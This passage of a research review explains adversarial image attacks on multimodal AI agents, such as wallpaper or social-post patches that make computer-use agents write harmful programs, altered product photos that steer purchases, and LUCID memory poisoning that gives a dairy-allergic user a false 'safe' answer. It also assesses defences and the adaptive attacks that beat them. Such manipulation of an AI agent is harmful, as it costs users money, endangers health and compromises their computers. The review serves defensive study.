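For example, if the photo's share of the attention rises from 5% to 50%, the logarithm of that share rises from −3.0 to −0.7, wherever the photo is on the screen. When Qwen3-VL replied with only an action, it chose the attacker's product 80.8% of the time under this attack, 32.5% under a direct attack on its output and 20.2% with the original photo.

### A patch that makes the agent write a program

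Aichberger and colleagues hid their attack in an almost invisibly altered area of the screen, which they call a malicious image patch. The patch was the centre of a desktop wallpaper in one version and the picture in a post on the social network Bluesky in the other.

Both patches were much larger than a product thumbnail. The wallpaper patch measured 1,000 by 1,000 pixels on a 3,239 by 2,159 screen, or 14% of the area, and the picture in the post covered about 12%. The perturbation budget was also larger, at 25/255, although the researchers reduced it towards the edges of the wallpaper patch, so the limit there averaged only about 3/255.

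The method is that of the captioner attack, with a program in place of a caption and with all changes confined to the patch.

The attacker can't compute gradients through the parser, so Aichberger and colleagues ran the parser first, placed the patch where it had drawn no boxes, and checked that the altered pixels did not change its output. They also had to account for the agent's software shrinking the screenshot before the model receives it.

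The attacks tried to make the model write one of two programs. One, 33 tokens long, fills the computer's memory with junk data. The other, 52 tokens long, opens a pornographic website, which could get an employee fired. An attack counted as successful only if the model wrote the entire program exactly.

The search stopped once every token had a probability of at least 99%, but small chances of error add up over a long program. A model that picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities would write the shorter program (33 tokens) correctly at least 0.99³³ ≈ 72% of the time and the longer one (52 tokens) at least 0.99⁵² ≈ 59% of the time. A model that always picks the most probable token would write both correctly every time, so the measured rates depend on how the agent picks its tokens.

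### New requests, screens and parsers

Most of the tests used an agent running on the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta. The table gives the success rates when the model always picked the most probable token. Where there are two figures, each is for one of the two programs.

| Patch made on | Tested on | Wallpaper | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, one screen | New requests, same screen | 78%, 91% | 57%, 100% |
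| One request, one screen | Same request, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests, new screens | 100% | 100% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | The same, with another parser | 40%, 59% | 62%, 98% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New screens, after earlier steps | – | 42%, 67% |

A patch made on a single screen stopped working when anything else on that screen changed. Making the patch on many screens solved this but took 20,000 to 28,000 search steps instead of at most 3,000. When the agent picked tokens at random, these patches still succeeded 75% to 90% of the time on new requests and screens, and 24% to 71% of the time with the other parser.

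The new screens differed less than a real user's screens would. The desktop icons moved but never covered the patch, and the altered post was always first in the feed.

For the last row of the table, the agent started from an empty desktop and was asked to summarise the latest content on Bluesky. It took between one and ten steps to reach the site, and the researchers then placed the patch on its screenshots. Success fell from 100% to 67% for one program and 42% for the other, probably because the prompt now contained a record of earlier actions. Aichberger and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the patches work regardless of when an agent encounters them. Their success rates leave out agents that never reach the post, and when the agent picked tokens at random, it failed to reach the site in four runs out of five.

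Aichberger and colleagues also suggest that a patch could make an agent share the post containing it, which would spread the attack from one user's agent to the next, but they did not test this.

### The model left out of the search

To test whether one patch could attack several models, the researchers made a wallpaper patch using three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision at once. These were the 11-billion-parameter model with and without instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions) and the 90-billion-parameter model with it. The patch succeeded at least 91% of the time on each.

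They then tried the patch on the remaining version, which has 90 billion parameters and no instruction training. It never succeeded, with either old or new requests and screens. The patch made the program slightly more probable, but not enough for the model to write it.

This failure is striking because the fourth model is closely related to the other three. Han and colleagues' click-targeting attack, WebMirage, transferred well between closely related models, and Seip and Hein report that their attack also works on fine-tuned versions of the model they used to make it. The difference may be that Aichberger and colleagues' image had to achieve more. In Seip and Hein's shop, the agent only had to pick one of five products, whereas Aichberger and colleagues needed it to produce 33 correct tokens in a row. If the probability of each correct token fell from 99% to 90% on a new model, a model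 sampling from those probabilities would write the whole program only 0.9³³ = 3% of the time.

A patch made on open Llama models is therefore very unlikely to make an agent built on GPT or Claude write the attacker's program. Aichberger and colleagues point out that if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, an attack that worked once in a million tries would still compromise hundreds of computers, but their tests give no reason to expect even that rate on a model that wasn't used to make the patch.

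Products built on open models are more exposed. Seip and Hein note that the licences of Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and GLM-4.6V allow commercial use, and that several companies build computer-use agents on open models.

### What is known about commercial computer-use agents

Images that change what a model perceives transfer much better than images that force it to write particular words. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) suggest this is because different models share low-level visual representations. They used a simple method to make images on open CLIP models, and these images misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In one example, a user asks which of three watches to buy, and the model recommends the one in the altered picture.

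But changing what an agent perceives gives the attacker less control than dictating its next program. Zhang and colleagues work out the limits by imagining an attacker who can make the model see any picture while people see the original. Even this attacker can only make the model do what an honest model would do if given that picture. In their example, an altered headline can't make Grok tell a user who asks about today's deaths that Elon Musk has died, because Grok finds no other report of his death. But if the attacker can ask who is in the picture, Grok answers "Elon Musk", and readers who see the original headline about a dead billionaire wrongly conclude that he has died.

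On the desktop, too, an altered picture is more dangerous when the user's task depends on it, for example when the agent has to choose a product or decide which photos to delete. If the task is to set a timer, an agent that mistakes its wallpaper for a picture of a train still has no reason to open a website.

Researchers have tested commercial models in computer-use tasks with other kinds of manipulation. *Agent Data Injection* used readable text, such as a fake review that made Claude for Chrome order a product. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) added visible decoy icons to screenshots, and in one case Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked outside the element that the user wanted.

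*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reworded the user's own instructions. It took 117 reworded instructions that had made Claude 4.5 Haiku or Opus do something unsafe and gave them to other agents, including OpenAI's Operator and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They caused unsafe behaviour 35.0% of the time in EvoCUA-32B and 37.6% in EvoCUA-8B, two open agents, and more often in the commercial ones. The study altered no images, so its results can't be used to estimate how often an altered photo would succeed.

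Published success rates for almost invisible image changes on a current commercial computer-use agent are hard to find, and the closest evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues misled current commercial models with single pictures, as did Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy. But Seip and Hein's altered photos, shown among competing products, had almost no effect on two small commercial models.

### An image stored under a false meaning

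Some assistants keep a long-term memory of their conversations. After each exchange, the memory system converts the text and any picture into a vector and stores it. When the user later asks a question, the system converts the question into a vector, finds the most similar entries and adds them to the model's prompt. An altered picture can therefore mislead the assistant long after the user shared it.

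*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* by Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque introduces LUCID, an attack on such memories. The attacker alters the user's own pictures on their way to the assistant, for example by compromising the server that hosts them or software between the camera and the app. A web page could also contain an altered picture that the assistant stores.

In one of their examples, a user who is allergic to dairy shares a photo of pasta with Parmesan. The attacker alters the photo so that the model identifies the dish as a bowl of fresh fruit. The attacker wants the assistant to answer "yes" when the user later asks whether the dish is safe.

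LUCID first chooses a picture with the false meaning from a large collection. It favours pictures that the memory system is likely to retrieve for the question and whose captions contradict the true answer. The contradiction score is the caption's similarity to a false answer minus its similarity to the true one, similar to the score in the encoder attack. LUCID then alters the user's photo until three open encoders from the CLIP family match it to the chosen picture and its caption. The perturbation budget is 16/255, and the search builds on FOA-Attack.

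The attack comes in two forms. Poisoning replaces a photo with the altered one in an exchange whose text already describes the real event. Injection adds the altered photo along with a new topic and a neutral message, so the memory contains nothing that could contradict it.

LUCID chose its pictures using the text of the stored conversations, the test questions and the correct answers, even though Bouzidi and colleagues say their attacker knows nothing about the memory's content. A real attacker would have to guess what the user will ask.

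### Success rates on five memory systems

Bouzidi and colleagues tried LUCID on five memory systems. The test conversations came from five fictional users and contained 1,071 exchanges and 346 questions, which GPT-4o answered.

| Memory system | What it stores | Poisoning | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuRAG | A plain list of exchanges | 81.5% | 75.0% |
| UniversalRAG | Exchanges, with separate searches for text and pictures | 79.3% | 56.3% |
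| Mem0 | Facts that a model writes down about each exchange | 61.8% | 37.5% |
| AUGUSTUS | Linked exchanges with topic labels | 48.3% | 43.8% |
| NGMemory | Linked exchanges | 37.2% | 81.3% |

The averages are 61.6% for poisoning and 58.8% for injection (the paper reports 58.4%). Mem0 resembles an agent that captions its own images, because a commercial model describes each photo and the system stores facts from that description. The altered photo has to mislead that model, but if it does, the false description stays in memory as text.

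Bouzidi and colleagues also tried injection with other models, using UniversalRAG. Injection succeeded 81.3% of the time with GPT-4.1, 62.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 56.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 48.8% with GPT-4o mini. Most of the injection rates are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 tests. If so, injection succeeded 13 times with GPT-4.1 and nine times with GPT-4o (56.3%), a difference that could be due to chance.

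The two averages don't measure how often the user receives a wrong answer. For poisoning, an attack counted as successful if the assistant's response resembled the attacker's picture. When Bouzidi and colleagues stored the attacker's picture instead of an altered photo, the success rate was by definition the share of questions for which the system retrieved that picture. The drop in correct answers was much smaller, about 17% on every system, partly because the conversation text often contained the answer.

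For injection, the attacker wanted the model to give a particular false answer, which is closer to real harm. But in two of the four kinds of question, that answer was just "yes", meaning that a dish or a form of exercise was safe for the user. The paper doesn't report how often the model gave the same false answers with unaltered photos, so some of the successes may be mistakes it would have made anyway.

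It is also unclear how much the altered pixels contributed. According to the main text, the attacker changes only the image, but an appendix also describes replacing the stored caption. For poisoning, the new caption names the false answer at both the beginning and the end. If the tests with altered photos used such captions, part of the success came from text that this attacker isn't supposed to control. This could explain why the altered photos did about as well as the attacker's own pictures, which succeeded 68% of the time in poisoning and 58.8% in injection.

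Claude Haiku 4.5 is an exception that suggests the pixels did matter. In poisoning, the system retrieved the altered photo for 80.8% of the questions, but Claude's response resembled the attacker's picture in only 6.0% of cases, compared with 75.7% to 89.2% for the other models. With the attacker's own picture, Claude's rate was 80.0%. The altered photos still lowered the share of Claude's answers that a judge model marked correct, from 55% to 48%.

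In all of these tests, the assistant only answered questions, so the results show how a false memory could mislead a computer-use agent but not how often the agent would act on it.

### How long the false memory lasted

To test persistence, Bouzidi and colleagues asked about the altered photo immediately, after three further exchanges and after six. GPT-4o mini answered the questions.

| Exchanges after the altered photo | NGMemory | UniversalRAG |
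|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 65% |
| 3 | 55% | 45% |
| 6 | 50% | 75% |

Both systems retrieved the false entry at least 95% of the time at every interval. With altered photos, the rate on UniversalRAG first fell and then rose, although Bouzidi and colleagues write that the attack grows steadily stronger with time. The rates are all multiples of 5%, so each probably comes from about 20 questions, which is too few to establish a trend.

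Six exchanges is also a short test for a memory that is meant to last for months. A longer test could give a different result if many newer entries competed with the false one. However, a separate check found that the memory systems still stored every injected entry, so a false memory could remain available until the user or the developer deleted it.

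## Which defences lower the success rate, and at what cost?

A developer can try to stop an altered photo by warning the model about manipulated content, checking the captions, cleaning the image, retraining the encoder, or examining each action before the software carries it out. Most of these defences either require extra model calls or prevent the agent from completing some ordinary tasks.

Researchers often test a defence against attacks made without it in mind, but a real attacker may find out about the defence and adjust the image. This is called an adaptive attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that, in tests with injected text, adaptive attackers have repeatedly beaten defences that had looked robust. Adaptive tests were lacking for defences that inspect screenshots or proposed actions, so the benchmark places visible instructions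 on web pages and refines them using feedback from the defence. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), agents still lack effective defences against adversarial examples in multimodal settings, and the problem will probably remain difficult for a long time.

### Instructions to the model

The easiest defence to add is a few extra sentences in the prompt. Wu and colleagues told the policy model to follow the user's instructions strictly, ignore malicious instructions on the page, and rely on the image whenever it disagreed with its description. These safety prompts did not help against the captioner attack.

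Similar instructions about which source to focus on had little effect in Deng and colleagues' tests.

Paraphrasing rewords text before the policy model receives it, which can break an attack that depends on exact words. It lowered the captioner attack's success rate with GPT-4o from 31% (62 tasks) to 27.5% (55 tasks), a difference that could be due to chance. A false caption usually keeps its meaning when reworded, so "a mobile phone in white" misleads an agent as well as "a white cellphone" does. An attacker who knew about the safety prompts or the paraphrasing would have little reason to change the attack.

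An instruction hierarchy builds such a rule into the model's training. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that this training explains why the captioner attack succeeded on only 31% of tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 67% with GPT-4V. Testing this would require two versions of GPT-4o that differ only in that training.

Even if the guess is right, an instruction hierarchy probably explains only part of the difference. If about 111 of the 200 tasks were illusioning tasks, which use false facts, the attack succeeded roughly 41 fewer times with new instructions on GPT-4o than on GPT-4V. It also succeeded roughly 30 fewer times with false facts, which a hierarchy doesn't address. Wu and colleagues recommend giving low priority to output from easily attacked components, such as an open captioner. That may stop the agent from following instructions in a caption, but an agent that needs captions to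 shop by colour still has to rely on them for facts.

### Removing or checking the captions

A developer can also do without the open captioner. The table shows the agents' benign success rates with each caption source, as reported in the first version of Wu and colleagues' study.

| Policy model | Captions from LLaVA | Captions from the agent's own model | No captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82% | 77% | 60% |
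| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 64% | 44% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 74% | 73% |

Removing the captions lowered GPT-4V's performance by 22 percentage points but GPT-4o's by only one. On GPT-4o, it also cut the success rate of the better image attack from 31% of all tasks to 10%. Dropping the captioner is therefore worthwhile for a policy model that reads screenshots well. The 10% is the encoder attack's success rate, so it already accounts for an attacker who knows that the captioner is gone.

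If the agent needs captions, its own model can write them (self-captioning) or write a second set to compare with the open captioner's. Captioning each image separately in this way cut the captioner attack's success rate to nearly zero. Wu and colleagues draw from this the general principle that an attacker can often fool one component, especially one with public parameters, but has much more trouble fooling several different components at once.

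The encoder attack can still get past this check because it targets the model that does the checking, but only if the photo makes that model write a caption that serves the attacker. This happened with 38% of GPT-4o's captions of its own images, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the attack would succeed at most 38% of the time.

They took the 38% from the self-captioning tests and did not measure it on the check itself. The true rate could be lower, since an agent doesn't always act on a false caption, and the same photo would also have to make LLaVA write something compatible. But the 38% is an upper limit only for the 2024 attack on GPT-4o. O-Attack made newer commercial models misdescribe 62% to 86% of photos, although under a looser definition of success, so a check that relies on one of those models might let more attacks through.

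The check takes as many calls as self-captioning, and 70% of the test pages had more than ten images. A page with eleven images takes eleven calls for the captions and one for the action, so ten steps through such pages take 120 calls instead of 10. Storing captions for later steps would save some calls, but each new page of search results has new photos to caption.

Checking only the photo of the product that the agent is about to choose would take just one extra call. This could catch a caption that calls a black phone white, but not one that makes the agent post a comment before it chooses anything. An evaluator that reviews the finished attempt also needs few calls, but even with accurate captions it lowered the captioner attack's success rate only from 31% to 25%.

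### Cleaning the image

Some defences change the pixels before the model receives them. JPEG compression discards fine detail, blurring averages neighbouring pixels, and random noise adds another pattern over the attacker's. Qian and Kang tested compression and blurring against PriceBlind, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Han and colleagues tested all three against WebMirage, with a budget of 16/255. In both tests the attacker had full access to the agent's model.

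| Cleaning step | Attack | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 50 | PriceBlind | 82% → 72% | 96% → 94% |
| Blur | PriceBlind | 82% → 68% | 96% → 92% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | WebMirage | 91.9% → 75.2% | 100% → 89.3% |
| Blur | WebMirage | 91.9% → 82.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Noise up to 8/255 | WebMirage | 91.9% → 81.4% | 100% → 90.2% |
| Noise up to 16/255 | WebMirage | 91.9% → 45.7% | 100% → 58.5% |

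Clean accuracy is the share of tasks the agent completes correctly when it is not under attack. It starts at 100% for WebMirage because Han and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent had completed without a defence. Only the strongest noise, as large as the attacker's budget, cut the attack's success rate by half, and it made the agent fail four in ten ordinary tasks. Blurring was a better trade-off because it lowered WebMirage's success rate by nine points without reducing clean accuracy, but most attacks still worked.

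Neither study reports an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to get past the cleaning step. Lin and colleagues tested one on web-shop pages, using visible changes to the photo. JPEG compression normally hinders attackers because it rounds numbers. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded number the same, so the gradients don't show the attacker how to change the image. An adaptive attacker computes the gradients as if the rounding were smooth. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradients over several noise patterns (two per step in this test) so that the image doesn't depend on any single one.

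Both defences worked much less well when the attacker knew about them. With JPEG compression, the agent chose correctly on 40.0% of 60 attacked pages when the attacker didn't know about the defence, but on only 8.3% when they did. With added noise, the rates were 39.6% and 12.1%. The attacker computed each image on the same page where the agent later saw it, which a seller normally can't do.

Lin and colleagues' own defence, DC-4, is a diffusion purifier. It adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to remove the noise, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. With DC-4, the agent chose correctly on 87.5% of attacked pages and 90% of clean ones. The 87.5% is for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, so the fair comparison is with JPEG's 40.0%, not its 8.3%.

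A seller attacking a closed model can't fit an image to its defences this precisely, but may not need to. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested a new transfer attack on six commercial models, with 100 pairs of images for each. The attack succeeded 80.3% of the time after JPEG compression at quality 75, and 66.5% of the time on average across five other cleaning methods, including reducing each colour to 16 levels and replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

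An improved version of M-Attack also remained strong against GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 after JPEG compression, according to *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026). These two studies used single pictures, so compression might weaken an attack more when a web page has already shrunk the photo to a thumbnail.

### Retraining the encoder

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the image. For an encoder, developers alter images during training and adjust the encoder until the altered images produce nearly the same vectors as the originals. Qian and Kang tested Robust-CLIP, which retrains the encoder this way, and AdPO, which trains a model to prefer correct answers to misled ones. They also tested a separate verification step before each click. All of these tests used the white-box attack on Mobile-Agent-v2.

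| Defence | PriceBlind's success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| Robust-CLIP | 58% | 93% |
| AdPO | 53% | 95% |
| Verification before acting | 12% | 88% |
| Verification and Robust-CLIP | 9% | 87% |

Robust-CLIP and AdPO reduced the agent's performance only slightly, but the attack still succeeded more than half of the time. Qian and Kang suggest that robust training protects mainly against changes that push an image's vector far in an arbitrary direction. The training may not protect against PriceBlind, because it moves the vector towards those of real, cheap goods, where an ordinary photo's vector could also lie.

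They did not test this explanation, and their figures are also consistent with another. PriceBlind's success rate fell further, to between 39% and 52%, on three other encoders that had no adversarial training. If the images for the defence test were made on the original encoder, part of Robust-CLIP's benefit may have come from using a different encoder. In that case, an attacker who recomputed the images on the retrained encoder might succeed more than 58% of the time.

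McDonald and colleagues' results give better evidence that robust training helps against transferred images, but they also show a larger drop in accuracy on unaltered images. Without reasoning, the retrained model FARE was 18 points more accurate than the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 on altered images, but eight points less accurate on unaltered ones. If an agent is built on a closed model, only the company that owns the model can retrain it this way.

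### Verification before acting

Verification lowered PriceBlind's success rate from 82% to 12%, a far larger drop than retraining achieved. Qian and Kang call the design Verify-then-Act and describe it only in outline. The model proposes an action, and a separate module uses fixed rules to check the user's most important constraints before the agent may act.

Suppose a user wants the cheapest coffee machine and the page offers one for $30 and one for $499. The altered photo leads the model to propose the $499 one. The module extracts both prices from the page's text and blocks the click because $499 isn't the lowest. The photo can't affect this check, however badly it misleads the model.

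The protection has a price on ordinary pages, where the agent's error rate tripled from 4% to 12%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If attackers have altered a fraction *p* of the pages, the agent makes a mistake without verification on

0.04(1 − *p*) + 0.82*p*

of all pages, and with verification on about 0.12 of them. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.10. Verification therefore reduces the total number of mistakes only if attackers have altered more than about one page in ten. But the mistakes may not be equally serious. An unnecessary block wastes some of the user's time, while a successful attack could cost them $2,000.

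It is unclear how much of the remaining 12% attack success is due to the altered photo, since the agent with verification also made mistakes on 12% of clean pages. If it chose the expensive item on those pages, the photo no longer had any effect. If the module blocked correct purchases there, the photo still caused most of the 12%. Adding Robust-CLIP lowered attack success to 9%, about what independent defences would achieve (12% × 58/82 = 8.5%), but the improvement is only six pages out of 200.

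Qian and Kang did not test attacks on the verification step, although they acknowledge that an attacker could target the software that reads the prices. A seller who can change only their own photo would find this harder than misleading the model, because the price usually appears outside the photo. Printing a false price inside the photo might work if the software read it instead of the real one, but people could notice it.

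Fixed rules can check a constraint only if the user states it precisely and the page gives the relevant information as text. They can compare prices or enforce a $50 limit, but they can't confirm that a shirt is green when only the photo shows its colour. They therefore offer little protection against the 2024 illusioning attacks that changed a product's apparent colour or shape.

Qian and Kang recommend asking a human to review a decision when the picture and the text conflict, and this may be the best check in such cases. The altered photo looks ordinary to people, so a user who wanted a white phone would recognise a black one before paying. These reviews take up the user's attention, including on the many untampered pages where text and image also disagree.

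### Detectors, monitors and random labels

Other researchers have built defences that examine the page's text, its captions or the agent's next action. Han and colleagues tested three of them against WebMirage.

| Defence | What it examines | WebMirage's success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.9% | 100% |
| WebSentinel | Page text, for injected instructions | 86.5% | 98.6% |
| Consistency Check | Separate captions of the images | 90.5% | 92.5% |
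| WebGuard | The risk of the proposed action | 91.9% | 100% |

WebMirage gives these defences little to detect. It adds no text for WebSentinel to find. The Consistency Check follows Wu and colleagues' idea of captioning each image separately, but WebMirage can change which item the agent clicks without changing how a model would describe the photo. This check lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points and the attack's success rate by only 1.4 points. WebGuard assesses whether an action is risky, and clicking a product is normal for a shopping agent. Han and colleagues did not adapt the attack to these defences, so an attacker who knew about them is unlikely to do much worse.

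They also designed a defence specifically against WebMirage. They call it adaptive, meaning that the defence is fitted to the attack, not that the attacker knows the defence. WebMirage makes the model output the label of the attacker's item, normally a short one such as "A". The defence replaces every label at each step with a random six-character one, such as "D7F3C9". Each character has 16 possible values, so there are 16⁶ (about 16.8 million) possible labels, and the attacker has to finish the image before knowing which one the item will get.

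On 630 shopping tasks with SeeAct, random labels cut the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, but they also cut accuracy on clean tasks from 100% to 15.9%. With LLaVA-1.5, the agent clicked the attacker's item in 11.8% of attacked tasks and completed only 10.8% of clean ones. The attack may therefore have failed mainly because the models could not use the new labels, whether or not the photo had misled them.

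Han and colleagues suggest that models could learn to use random labels through training, but the protection might not survive, because a model that handles random labels well might also find the right label for the attacker's item. Random labels also wouldn't directly protect against the encoder attack, which doesn't target a label.
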